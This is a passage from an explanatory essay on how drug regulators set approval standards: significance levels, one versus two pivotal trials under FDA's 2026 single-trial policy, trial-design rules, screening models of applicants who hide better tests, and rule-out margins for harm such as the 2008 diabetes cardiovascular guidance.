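| Profit from approval divided by cost of trial | Lowest prior at which the company tests | Highest false-positive share |
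|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 23% |
| 20 | 3% | 49% |
| 40 | 0% | 100% |

Paying for a trial is strong evidence that an applicant is confident in its product when the possible profit is only a few times the trial's cost. When the possible profit is 40 times the cost, paying is no evidence of confidence, because even an applicant that doubts its product can expect to break even.

The share of approved drugs that are ineffective can rise abruptly once companies that know their drugs don't work can break even by applying. In one of Bates and colleagues' examples, a trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. One company in a hundred has a drug with an 80% chance of working, and the rest know that theirs don't work. Just below a level of 1%, only the promising companies apply, and about 3% of the approved drugs are ineffective. At 1%, the others can break even and apply too, and the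 share jumps to 93%.

Bates and colleagues recommend setting the level at about a quarter of the cost-to-profit ratio, which keeps the false-positive share below 25%. They accept a share this high because they think refusing an effective drug usually does more harm than approving an ineffective one. For a $50 million trial and a $1 billion profit, the level would be 1.25%.

Bates and colleagues prove that the limit on the false-positive share holds for a group of companies as a whole if they at least break even on average, so not every company has to judge its own drug correctly. They argue that drug companies couldn't stay in business if they systematically lost money on trials. That argument is reasonable for the industry overall, but less reassuring for start-ups, which can spend investors' money on unlikely drugs for years before failing. The proof also assumes that every trial in the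 group has the same cost and the same reward.

A regulator that infers a prior from a company's willingness to pay for a trial has to be careful about adding data from earlier studies, because it could count the same evidence twice. A company often decides to pay for a large trial because its early study went well, so its willingness to pay already reflects that study.

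## Deciding how many studies to require

One successful trial at the 2.5% significance level is weak evidence for a product that was unlikely to work in the first place. The regulator can respond by lowering the significance level or by asking for a second trial. For decades, the FDA generally asked drug companies for two successful trials, but in February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial with supporting evidence would be the new default.

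### One trial against two

An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and a 0.0625% chance of passing two independent ones. Suppose again that one drug in ten works and that each trial has 90% power. Among 1,000 drugs, requiring two trials instead of one reduces the average number of effective drugs that pass from 90 to 81, and the average number of ineffective drugs that pass from about 22 to less than one. The share of passing drugs that are ineffective falls from 20% to 0.7%.

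The second trial also fails nine effective drugs that passed the first. Whether a second trial is worthwhile depends on the prior, even if trials cost nothing. With the running example's gains and losses, it raises the regulator's net gain from about 68 to 80 per 1,000 applications when one drug in ten works, but lowers it from about 253 to 243 when three in ten do. The regulator should ask for the second trial only if the prior is below 21%. If approving a bad drug does three times as much harm as approving a good one does good, that threshold is 45%.

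One larger trial can give the same statistical protection as two smaller ones with fewer patients in total. Suppose the two trials enrol 500 people each and together give an effective drug an 81% chance of success. A single trial of about 800 people, held to a significance level of 0.0625%, gives the drug the same chance. With all 1,000 people, the chance would be 91%.

The two-trial rule needs more patients because it ignores how strongly each trial succeeded. A drug with z-scores of 3 and 1.9 fails the rule because 1.9 is just below the cutoff of 1.96, while a drug with two scores of 2 passes. Yet the drug that fails has better evidence, with a pooled p-value of 0.03%, compared with 0.23% for the drug that passes.

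Requiring two trials strongly deters bluffing. A company that knows its drug is useless and has to pay for both trials at the start breaks even only if approval is worth 3,200 times the cost of one trial. For $50 million trials, that is $160 billion, compared with $2 billion when one trial is enough. If the company can run the trials in turn and stop after a failure, it will usually pay for only one, and the figure drops to about $82 billion, which is still more than almost any drug is worth.

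The same requirement keeps out some good products with small markets. An applicant that thinks its product has a 30% chance of working will run one $50 million trial if approval is worth at least $174 million. If it needs two successful trials, approval has to be worth about $264 million when it runs them one after the other, and $411 million when it pays for both at the start.

All these figures are for a company that runs exactly two trials. If it runs five and approval requires any two to succeed, an ineffective drug has a 0.6% chance of passing, almost ten times as high. Suppose two of the five trials have z-scores of 2 and the other three have scores of 0. The drug would pass, but the pooled p-value is 3.7%, which would be too high for a single trial to succeed.

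Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2017) simulated drugs with two statistically significant trials and found that the strength of the evidence varied widely. In some cases, mostly when the drug had no effect and there had been many small trials, the combined data favoured the conclusion that it didn't work. A regulator that requires two successful trials therefore also needs to know about the failed ones. In its 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which followed the February announcement, FDA commits to considering all relevant trials.

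### Flaws that a larger trial repeats

A larger trial reduces the role of chance but doesn't correct a flaw in the design. FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. If the drug's effects reveal to patients that they aren't taking the placebo, they may try harder.

Suppose this makes a useless drug look half as effective as the trial was designed to detect. The drug then has a 37% chance of passing an ordinary 500-patient trial and a 12% chance of passing the 800-patient trial at the stricter level. Enlarging the stricter trial to 1,000 patients raises the chance to 17%, because the false effect stands out more clearly from the noise. The drug has a 13% chance of passing two 500-patient trials if both have the flaw, and a 0.9% chance if only one does.

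A regulator doesn't know in advance which designs are flawed. The next table shows how often an ineffective drug passes if each design has a 10% chance of this flaw, independently of the others.

| Evidence required | No chance of a flaw | 10% chance of a flaw in each design |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary trial | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| One large trial at 0.0625% | 0.0625% | 1.3% |
| Two trials with the same design | 0.0625% | 1.4% |
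| Two trials with different designs | 0.0625% | 0.35% |

The last three options are equally safe if trials have no flaws, but if they do, two different designs are about four times as safe as the alternatives. FDA likewise says that a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both of two non-identical trials. Using non-identical trials can also show which patients benefit. In one of FDA's examples, a company tests a diabetes drug in patients who rely on diet and exercise, and again in patients who already take two or three other medicines.

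An applicant who designs both trials has little reason to vary the feature that helps its product. If patients' expectations inflate a symptom score, for example, the applicant can change the hospitals and the dose in the second trial but keep the score. A second trial is more informative if the regulator decides which features must differ from the first.

Even an identical second trial protects against a lucky result. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, the aducanumab trial that succeeded, FDA might have seen no sign that the result was hard to repeat.

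### How the law came to allow one trial

Section 505(d) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The definition uses the plural "investigations" but gives no number. In *Outrage of the Month*, Steinbrook (2026), who directs health research at the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, explains that FDA generally interpreted the 1962 law as requiring at least two successful trials.

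Congress changed the definition in 1997 to let FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence, if FDA decides that the two are enough to establish that the drug works. The company can obtain the confirmatory evidence before or after the trial. The statute doesn't define confirmatory evidence or specify how strong it has to be, so FDA has had to work this out in guidance.

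Its 1998 guidance gave examples. A 2019 draft added advice on rare diseases and on diseases without effective treatment, and described one large multicentre trial as a way of meeting the two-trial standard. A 2023 draft focused on the confirmatory evidence and listed seven types, including patient records from ordinary care and studies of other drugs in the same class, according to Citeline's *Real-World Data Or Studies Of Competitor Drugs Can Serve As Confirmatory Evidence*.

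In February 2026, FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in a medical journal that the agency would by default require one adequate and well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). A pivotal trial is one on which the approval mainly rests. FDA kept the right to ask for more, for instance when it is unclear how a drug works, or when the trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome or has some other weakness.

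FDA's revised draft guidance, published in June, discusses one-trial programmes before programmes with several trials, but it doesn't call one trial the default. Lawyers at two firms read the draft as a reversal. Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026) describes a move from the two-trial default to what had been the exception. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) treats one trial plus confirmatory evidence as the new default requirement.

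In its notice of the revision, FDA says it removed the passage treating one trial as equivalent to two because the passage may have caused confusion. Under the statute, a company that relies on one trial always needs confirmatory evidence, even if that trial, like the 800-patient one, statistically matches two ordinary trials.

Comments on the draft closed on 22 September 2026 (Goodwin, *FDA revises draft guidance on substantial evidence of effectiveness*, 2026). FDA plans to withdraw the 1998 guidance once the draft is final, but it doesn't appear to have finalised it by early December. The decision may fall to yet another leader, since acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas resigned effective 4 December and Sara Brenner is to replace him (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

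### What can stand in for the second trial

Under the June draft, a company with one trial generally needs either strong confirmatory evidence or a trial that is highly persuasive by itself.

Strong confirmatory evidence usually comes from other adequate and well-controlled trials. For example, a company seeking approval for a drug in an early stage of a cancer might cite trials showing that it works against a more advanced stage. It could also cite trials of approved drugs that act in the same way. FDA considers how similar the diseases, mechanisms and measured outcomes are, and how many approved drugs are in the class.

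The value of this evidence depends on how much more often it turns up for drugs that work than for drugs that don't. If one drug in ten works, the odds that a given drug works are 1 to 9. Effective drugs pass an ordinary trial 90% of the time and ineffective ones 2.5% of the time, a ratio of 36, so one pass raises the odds to 4 to 1 and a second raises them to 144 to 1. Suppose that instead of a second trial, the company has laboratory evidence that 90% of effective drugs and 30% of ineffective ones would produce. The odds then rise only to 12 to 1, and the false-positive share is 7.7%, well below the 20% for one trial alone but well above the 0.7% for two.

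Evidence from a successful class of drugs can reduce the share of false positives further. If 70% of the candidates in a class work, 1.2% of positive results from single trials at the 2.5% significance level will be false.

A company without such evidence needs a highly persuasive trial. FDA expects the trial to run at many sites, enroll a broad range of patients, including enough Americans, and compare the drug with current care. It should measure a very serious outcome, such as death or irreversible harm, and have enough power to show an effect convincingly. FDA also wants supporting results on other outcomes and across the main groups of patients, with little missing data. The early results that justified starting such a trial may be enough confirmatory evidence.

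But the prior already includes those early results, so counting them again as confirmation adds nothing. If the prior is still low, the protection has to come from the trial alone, which requires a stricter significance level.

In the draft, FDA recognises that the appropriate level depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. When that probability is low, for example because the disease and the drug's mechanism are poorly understood, one trial at 2.5% may not be enough. This improves on a single cutoff for every drug, but FDA doesn't give a stricter figure or explain how to estimate the probability.

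FDA can also relax its requirements for diseases that are severe, rare or lack good treatments. It may accept a significance level above 2.5% or weaker confirmatory evidence. If a single faulty gene causes a disease, for instance, data showing that the drug corrects the fault may count as confirmatory evidence. Records of how the disease progresses without treatment can support a trial that shows a marked gain in survival, as long as the company hasn't used the same records as the trial's comparison group.

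These adjustments can conflict. A drug for a fatal and poorly understood disease has a low prior probability of working, which calls for a stricter level, but the lack of treatments calls for a looser one. FDA could resolve the conflict by minimising expected loss if it stated a prior and the harm of each error. The draft lists the considerations but leaves the agency to weigh them.

Companies therefore cannot be sure that one trial will be enough. FDA asks them to discuss a single-trial plan before the trial starts, but it decides whether the evidence is sufficient only after seeing the results. If it then asks for another trial, the company is in much the same position as the applicant in Henry and Ottaviani's model, whose regulator can always ask for more research. A company that expects this request may not start the first trial.

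### How often one trial was already enough

The change is smaller than the announcement suggests, because many drugs already reached the market on one trial. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites a count by AgencyIQ, a regulatory research firm, in which 66% of the new molecular entities that FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 relied on one clinical trial. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said over half of approvals had one trial plus supportive evidence.

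In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. The number of studies per approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. Kaplan discusses this trend alongside the 21st Century Cures Act, but with only one earlier year for comparison, the data can't show that the law caused it. We also can't tell from the most common number what proportion of drugs had a single study.

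These counts don't show that the single-trial drugs had weak evidence. Califf noted that many of the heart trials he had worked on were so large that they essentially met the statistical criteria of the two-trial rule. Researchers would also need to know each trial's p-value and the prior probability that the drug works to judge the effect of fewer trials.

Cancer companies will probably notice the least difference. Kristen Hege, a former research executive at Bristol Myers Squibb, told BioSpace that she hadn't run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. The policy could matter more for psychiatric, metabolic and immune diseases, where companies have usually needed two. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expects FDA to keep asking for two trials for common diseases. He thinks the main change is in bargaining power, because companies used to have to argue that one trial was enough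 and now FDA has to tell them when it isn't.

### The dispute over the new default

Prasad and Makary accept that requiring two trials instead of one cuts the false-positive rate for an inert substance from 250 to 6 in 10,000. They argue that few of the drugs companies now test are inert, because companies know much more about how their drugs act. In effect, they claim that the prior probability that a drug works has risen. If half of the drugs in final trials work, few of those that pass one trial are ineffective, and requiring a second may well do more harm than good. But they don't estimate the prior, and a drug can hit its biological target without helping patients much. Aducanumab removed plaque as intended, but experts still disagreed about whether it slowed the disease.

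FDA approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. Its effect on deaths later showed up in national cancer statistics. A drug that effective would almost certainly have passed a second trial too. The number of trials matters most for drugs with modest effects, which are harder to tell apart from useless ones.

The argument from cost is stronger. Prasad and Makary estimate that one pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and such trials can take years. Dropping the second trial would make some products with small markets worth testing. Prasad and Makary also hope to weaken the claim that research costs justify high drug prices, though a company can keep the savings as profit.

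They also point out that even four trials can mislead if all of them use a poor comparison or an unreliable outcome. They would rather reviewers concentrate on making one trial good. Repeating a bad design does add little, as the table of flaws shows. But FDA could scrutinize two trials just as closely, and a second trial with a different design would still expose flaws that reviewers missed in the first.

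Former officials objected mainly to how FDA made the change. Peter Pitts, once an associate commissioner, called it brave but precipitous. He asked which data supported it and whether the two leaders had consulted FDA's staff, companies or patients. Califf found the factors in the article reasonable but thought the article was too short to include all the clarifications a policy needs. Richard Pazdur, who had led FDA's cancer centre for many years, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving.

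Steinbrook asked whether an opinion article was official policy or the view of two people who might soon leave. Both had left by the end of May. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* reports that FDA later said two other articles by Prasad and Makary were not statements of policy. The June draft partly answers this objection to the one-trial policy, since FDA issued it through its normal procedure and invited comments. But even a final version wouldn't bind the agency, and a company planning a trial that will take years needs a rule that stays in place when commissioners change.

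Steinbrook is more worried about consistency than about the number of trials. In March 2026, FDA approved leucovorin for a rare brain condition based on published case reports and its own literature review, without a clinical trial. Over the preceding eight months, it had rejected or refused about 20 drugs for rare diseases. These cases may differ in ways that justify the decisions, but companies can't plan for an unpredictable cutoff.

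Fewer trials also mean fewer patients in whom to notice side effects. Suppose half the patients in each 500-person trial receive the drug, and it seriously harms one in 200 of those who take it. One trial has a 71% chance of including at least one such case, and two trials together have a 92% chance. FDA's draft notes that a company may need a larger, longer or additional trial to assess safety, even if one trial is enough to show that the drug works.

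An industry expert who spoke to Al-Faruque anonymously expects future data to show whether the one-trial model leads to better decisions. The comparison will be difficult because FDA is likely to ask for second trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear or its first trial has weaknesses. Drugs approved on one trial could then turn out better than the others because they had better prospects from the start.

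## Deciding whether to regulate the test, the result or both

A regulator that asks for a second trial with a different design is regulating the test as well as the result. A rule on results alone is enough if the regulator sees the whole design, computes the posterior correctly and keeps to its cutoff.

Suppose each product has a 30% prior chance of being good, and the regulator has committed to approving any product whose chance is at least 75% after testing. One applicant runs a test that 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones pass. Another runs a test that 45% of good products and 5% of bad ones pass. A product that passes either test has a 79% chance of being good, so the regulator should approve it in both cases. The second test is worse because it fails more than half of the good products, but rejecting the products that pass would mean losing the remaining good ones too. The regulator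 doesn't need to ban such tests, since applicants that want approval already have a reason to avoid them.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, also find that a standard can work when the seller chooses the test. In their model, a seller who doesn't know an asset's quality can pay for a test and decide whether to disclose the result. Sellers tend to choose pass-fail tests. A social planner can make these tests more informative and reduce wasteful spending on them by raising the certification standard.

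### Where a rule on results fails

A regulator may be unable to keep to its cutoff after seeing a promising result, and applicants who expect this will design their tests for a posterior of 0.5. If a design rule lets at most 10% of bad products pass, a pass brings the posterior to 0.81 and the regulator gains 230 per 1,000 applications instead of nothing. The regulator can keep to this rule more easily than to a cutoff if it checks the design before the test starts, because nobody knows then whether the product would pass and the applicant can still change the test.

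A cutoff stated as a p-value doesn't account for power or bias. If each product has a 30% prior chance of being good and the significance level is 2.5%, about 6% of the products that pass are bad when the trial has 90% power, but 23% are bad when it has 20% power. Even with 90% power, the share of bad products rises to 46% if patients can tell who is taking the drug and this makes every drug look better by half the effect the trial was designed to detect. A regulator could allow for both problems by computing the posterior probability that a product is good, provided it knew the size of the bias. If it looks only at the p-value, it needs separate rules on power and blinding.

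Some choices can change the result without leaving a record the regulator can check. Suppose a trial of a useless drug enrols 100 mildly ill patients, 60% of whom recover anyway, and 100 severely ill patients, 20% of whom do. Doctors choose who gets the drug and pick 70 of the mild cases and 30 of the severe ones. Of the patients on the drug, 48% recover, compared with 32% of the others, and the p-value is about 1%. If the doctors recorded how ill each patient was, a statistician could correct for the difference, but they may have relied on an impression they never wrote down. Random assignment removes the doctors' choice, and the regulator can check the assignment list far more easily than the doctors' motives.

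### Applicants who hide better tests

A regulator may fully understand a test without knowing that the applicant could have run a better one. *Screening for Choice Sets* examines this problem for an applicant that knows which tests are feasible and can conceal some of them but can't invent any. Once the applicant discloses a test, the regulator knows exactly how informative it is.

In the model's approval example, a test with 80% accuracy passes 80% of good products and fails 80% of bad ones. An applicant can use its most accurate test, or blur it by counting some fails as passes. At a prior of 0.3, a pass justifies approval only if the test is at least 70% accurate. Above that level, greater accuracy reduces the applicant's chance of approval. A 70% accurate test passes 42% of all products, while a perfect one passes only the 30% that are good. If the regulator asked for the best test available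 and judged the result on its merits, an applicant with a perfect test would claim to have a poor one.

The best rule combines a minimum standard with a cap on the probability of approval. The regulator never approves a product whose posterior is below 0.5, the point at which the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting. All applicants who can meet that standard get the same chance of approval, however good their tests are, so they gain nothing by hiding their better tests. The next table shows the regulator's gain per 1,000 applications under two caps.

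| Accuracy of the applicant's best test | Approvals without a cap | Gain if the regulator knew every feasible test | Gain with a cap of 30% | Gain with a cap of 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| 90% | 56% | 200 | 176 | 164 |
| 100% | 60% | 300 | 300 | 220 |

Without a cap or a stricter cutoff, the regulator gains nothing from any of these applicants, because each blurs its test until a pass only just justifies approval. The best cap depends on which tests applicants are likely to have. Of the two caps in the table, 38% is better only if many applicants' best test is around 80% accurate.

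As with the quotas discussed earlier, an applicant that cares only about approval has no reason to prefer its best test to a more lenient one. The gains in the table assume that it still chooses the test the regulator prefers. A real regulator would probably have to make the chance of approval rise slightly with the quality of the test.

A cap on approvals also means refusing some products that passed. An applicant whose best test is 80% accurate passes 38% of the time. If approvals are capped at 30%, the regulator has to refuse about a fifth of those passes at random, although each product that passed has a 63% chance of being good. A drug agency could hardly defend such random refusals to patients.

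A more practical finding in *Screening for Choice Sets* is that having more tests available without the applicant's help never leaves the regulator worse off, and may leave it better off, because the applicant then has less to withhold. The regulator can also learn from other applicants which tests are feasible. If one company has run a blinded trial of a similar product, the next will struggle to claim that blinding is impossible.

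Alternatively, the regulator can offer several tests and treat the applicant's choice as evidence. *Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests* shows that even when one available test is more informative than all the others, the best menu sometimes includes a less informative one.

### Tests that applicants can decline and data they can withhold

A drug company has to run a trial before it can sell its drug, but the maker of a product already on sale may be able to decline a test that could damage its reputation. In *Test design under voluntary participation*, Rosar (2017) looks for the test that reveals the most about someone who can decline it. The person is unsure of their own quality, wants others to think well of them and dislikes the risk of a bad result. For a large class of such preferences, the best test has two results and never passes anyone of bad quality, although it may fail some people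 of good quality.

Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being good. A fully accurate test would move this to either 100% or zero. If a test instead passes half of good products and no bad ones, a pass still proves that the product is good, but a product that fails has a one-in-three chance of being good. Failing this test does less damage than failing the fully accurate one, so the maker is more willing to take part. The applicant in the running example uses the opposite kind of test, which passes every good product and some bad ones.

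An earlier paper, *Imperfect private information and the design of information–generating mechanisms* (Rosar and Schulte, 2011), reaches a similar result. It finds that letting some people decline to take part is often best, because declining reveals what they privately know. Having everyone take part can be best only if their private information is very accurate. These findings are more relevant to voluntary certification than to drug approval, where a company mainly needs to clear the cutoff.

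The regulator's own tests can also make applicants less open. *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger, 2020) studies certifiers that rely partly on what applicants disclose and partly on their own investigations. If a certifier can't commit to how much it will investigate, applicants may disclose less. The certifier may do better by committing to a method that is more expensive or less accurate. Their 2019 working paper adds that committing to simple testing rules can make society better off. For example, a drug company might keep an exploratory analysis to itself if it expected the FDA to respond by asking for another trial. The FDA could reassure the company by fixing in advance what it will ask for, but it might then have to leave some doubts uninvestigated.

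### How FDA regulates both

FDA's design rules are in a regulation called *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (21 CFR 314.126), which it last amended in 2002. Their purpose is to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that improves by itself, the placebo effect or biased observation. The main rules cover five parts of a trial:

- The control has to allow a valid comparison. The company can compare the drug with a placebo, another dose, no treatment, an existing drug or records of earlier patients. FDA usually reserves the last of these for special cases, such as cancers with high and predictable mortality, or general anaesthetics, whose effect is obvious.
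- The method of assigning patients should produce groups that are similar in age, severity of disease and other treatments. In a trial whose groups run at the same time, this ordinarily means random assignment.
- The company has to limit bias among patients, observers and the people who analyse the data, for instance by blinding them.
- The endpoint, which is the outcome that the trial measures, needs a well-defined and reliable method of assessment.
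- The protocol should describe the planned analysis, and the report should describe the one that the company used. The analysis should also consider whether the groups were comparable and how any interim analyses affected the result.

The regulation mostly describes what each feature has to achieve and lets the company choose how. It doesn't set a minimum number of patients or a p-value.

A trial can have all these features and still mislead. Suppose a blinded, randomised trial gives a useless drug to 250 patients and a placebo to another 250, and 100 in each group recover. The drug has unpleasant side effects, and 50 of the patients taking it who aren't getting better drop out. If the company counts only the patients who remain, the recovery rate is 50% on the drug and 40% on placebo, with a p-value of about 1.7%. In its 2026 draft guidance on substantial evidence, FDA warns that extensive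 dropout can make even a randomised, double-blind trial inadequate.

The draft also requires the effect to be large enough to be clinically meaningful in FDA's judgement, because a very large trial can detect an improvement too small for patients to notice. A small effect may be enough if it concerns survival or irreversible harm.

A strong result can sometimes make up for a weak design. FDA may accept a comparison with patients outside the trial if the two groups are very similar, the course of the disease is well known, the endpoint is objective and the estimated effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. In Camboni and Carnehl's model of certification, where the designer can test both investment and output, the best pass-fail test similarly accepts either a high output or a lower output combined with enough investment. The analogy is loose because investment in their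 model improves the product, whereas a better trial design improves only the evidence about it.

Commitment is also a problem for design rules. The director of FDA's main drug centre can waive any of the criteria for a particular study, before or after the study is done. A late waiver lets FDA use good evidence from an unusual trial, but it also lets FDA relax the design rules for a product whose results it likes. Under the regulation, uncontrolled studies can't be the sole basis for approval and FDA will not consider isolated case reports. This is hard to reconcile with the leucovorin approval, unless FDA waived the criteria or counted untreated patients as a historical control.

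### What design rules cost

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish three approaches to regulating companies. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods. Performance-based rules set a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. Management-based rules require the company to plan how it will control its risks. They argue that performance-based rules work well when the regulator can easily measure the result, and that technology-based rules work well when companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all.

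An approval cutoff is a performance-based rule, and a required trial design is a technology-based one. The usual argument for performance-based rules is weaker in product approval because the applicant runs the test that measures performance. Cars with defeat devices, for example, met the emissions limit in the standard laboratory test but exceeded it on the road.

One problem with prescribing the test is that the applicant often knows better than the regulator which patients are likely to respond or which measurement is most sensitive. Suppose approval is worth 60 to the applicant and the regulator requires a test that costs 40, although another test costs 20 and is just as informative. At a cutoff of 0.75, the applicant expects to earn 24 from approval, so it would pay for the cheaper test but not the required one. The regulator then loses its whole gain of 200 per 1,000 applications. It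 can avoid this loss by accepting an alternative test that the applicant shows to be as informative.

Rules also become outdated as better methods appear. FDA's regulation has lasted because most of its requirements are general, and the agency can update the details through guidance. But general rules give applicants less certainty, because a company can't tell from a word like "adequate" whether its trial will qualify.

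Applicants and reviewers may also come to treat compliance as proof that the test is sound. The trial with the dropouts was randomised, blinded and placebo-controlled, so a reviewer who checked only those features would have approved a useless drug.

Coglianese and Lazer see a role for management-based rules when companies differ and results are hard to measure. American food regulators, for instance, require meat and seafood processors to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and keep records. A similar rule for testing would require the applicant to list the ways a bad product could pass and explain how the test's design guards against each one. This would draw on the applicant's knowledge, but the applicant could leave out the most damaging possibility, so the regulator would need enough expertise to notice the omission.

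The table matches each failure to a rule and gives the rule's main drawback.

| Failure | Rule that answers it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can't keep to its cutoff | Limit the share of bad products that can pass, and check the design before the test | The regulator may waive the limit later |
| The cutoff is a p-value | Add requirements for power and for protection against bias | Trials cost more |
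| The applicant makes choices that the regulator can't check | Remove the choice, for example through random assignment | The required method may not suit every product |
| The applicant hides better tests | Combine a minimum standard with a cap on the probability of approval, or require a test known to be feasible | A cap means refusing some products that passed |
| The applicant can decline the test | Use a test that no bad product passes | Some good products fail |
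| The applicant withholds data because it fears more testing | Commit in advance to how much testing the regulator will do | Some doubts remain uninvestigated |
| The design is sound but the trial goes badly | Judge the conduct and the result as well as the design | The applicant can't be sure of the outcome |

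## Setting a minimum power and a margin of harm to rule out

A weak test helps the applicant if the regulator approves any product whose test finds no harm, because a hazardous product may pass. The opposite is true when the applicant has to show that its product works, since a good product may fail a weak test.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 products have a serious hazard, and the regulator approves a product unless its trial finds statistically significant harm. Trials of harmless products falsely find significant harm 2.5% of the time.

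| Power of the trial | Effective products that pass a trial for benefit | Hazardous products that pass a trial for harm | Share of products passing the harm trial that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 4% |

In a trial with 20% power, a clean result lowers the probability of a hazard only from 30% to 26%. An applicant that doesn't know whether its product is hazardous passes this trial 92% of the time, compared with 71% at 90% power. The weaker trial also needs about an eighth as many patients, so it costs the applicant less and gives it a better chance of approval.

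### Reversing the burden of proof

The regulator could require a minimum power, such as a 90% chance of detecting a hazard of a stated size. It can also reverse the burden of proof by setting a rule-out margin, a level of harm that the applicant's trial must show to be implausible. Usually the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, has to be below the margin.

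A small trial gives a wide interval, which is likely to include the margin even if the product is harmless. The next table applies this rule to the same trials, with the margin set at the size of the hazard.

| Power to detect the hazard | Harmless products that pass | Hazardous products that pass | All products that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.5% | 64% |

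The applicant now has a reason to run the larger trial, so the regulator doesn't need a separate rule on power. The chance that a hazardous product passes stays at 2.5% whatever the size of the trial.

### How much evidence rules out a margin

The simplest case is a trial in which no patient is harmed. If a product harms a share p of patients, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

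If none of 60 patients has an event, the true rate could still be 5%, and if none of 300 does, it could still be 1%. The same limits apply to any independent repeated trials, including an AI model's attempts at a dangerous task.

An applicant that plans for zero events is taking a risk. A 300-patient trial with no events can rule out a rate of 1%, but if the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of seeing no events is only 22%. Even if the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of at least one event. A sensible applicant therefore enrols more than the minimum number of patients and agrees in advance how many events the larger trial may have.

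The bound also assumes that the staff notice every event. If they notice only half, 300 patients with no recorded events rule out a rate of 2%, not 1%.

When events also occur without the product, the trial has to compare two groups. Let M be the margin, stated as a risk ratio (the risk with the product divided by the risk without it). With E events in total and groups of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√E. If the product has no effect on the risk, the estimate is less than 1.28 standard errors above zero in 90% of trials. The upper end of the interval is another 1.96 standard errors higher. For a harmless product to pass 90% of the time, the trial therefore needs

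events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln M)²

This formula reproduces the figures for diabetes drugs in the FDA slides that begin with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018). The slides assume that 3% of patients have an event each year.

| Risk ratio to rule out | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Highest estimate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 2,933 | 1.32 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
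| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

No trial can rule out every increase in risk, and each step towards a ratio of 1 requires more additional events than the last. The number of events needed also depends on the product's true effect. For a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.3, the applicant needs about 1,500 events if the product raises the risk by 10%, but about 310 if it lowers the risk by 10%.

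### The 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

The FDA approves drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Lower blood sugar protects the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but a drug can lower it and still harm the heart. In 2007, an analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, raised the risk of heart attack by 43%.

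Companies' approval trials were poorly suited to finding such a problem. Most lasted about six months, and many excluded patients with heart disease. FDA (2018) counted 40 cardiovascular events in the original programme for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Even with groups of equal size, 40 events give only a 13% chance of detecting a 30% increase in risk.

In July 2008 an advisory committee voted 14 to 2 for requiring a long-term cardiovascular trial or equivalent evidence for every new drug of this kind (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016, *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight*). Most members thought an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable.

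FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance for companies, set two margins. Before applying, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could win approval but generally had to run a trial after launch to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 when the company applied, a later trial might not be necessary.

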